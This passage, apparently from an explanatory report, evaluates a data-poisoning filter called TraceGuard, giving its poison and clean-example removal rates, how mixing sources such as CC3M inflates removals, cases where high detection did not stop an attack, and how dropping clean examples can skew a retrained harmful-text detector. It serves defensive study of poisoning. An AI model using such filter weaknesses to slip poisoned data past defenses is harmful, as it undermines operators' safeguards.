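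Across 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean examples. On data without poison, it still removed 5% to 10% of the examples when they came from one source and 20% when they came from four. If the procedure finds no clear group of suspicious examples, it uses the smallest removal share in its list, so it always removes some examples.

In the mixed dataset, the filter removed 41.4% of the examples from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, but only 5.7% of those from another source. When Li and colleagues filtered CC3M data on its own, they lost only 5% of it. Examples that were ordinary within their own collection apparently stood out when mixed with others. An operator who combines jailbreaks, customer questions and public datasets would have reason to worry about the same effect, although TraceGuard can't filter text-only data.

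A high detection rate also doesn't guarantee that an attack will fail. The filter removed 91% of the poisons in one attack, but the attack's success rate rose from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test of another attack, the filter found no poisons at any of the four poisoning rates below 5%, though it removed 10% of the data each time. This is puzzling because the filter caught every poison from the same attack in the main comparison, where the poisoning rate was apparently about 0.3%. How well the filter works seems to depend on details of the dataset that an operator couldn't check without knowing which examples were poisoned.

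Removing a few clean examples can create a spurious association. If a filter deleted the airline's six harmless texts as outliers and kept the 60 attacks, every remaining text that names the airline would be harmful. To notice the mistake, the operator would have to check which examples the filter removed from each group and repeat the paired test on the retrained detector.
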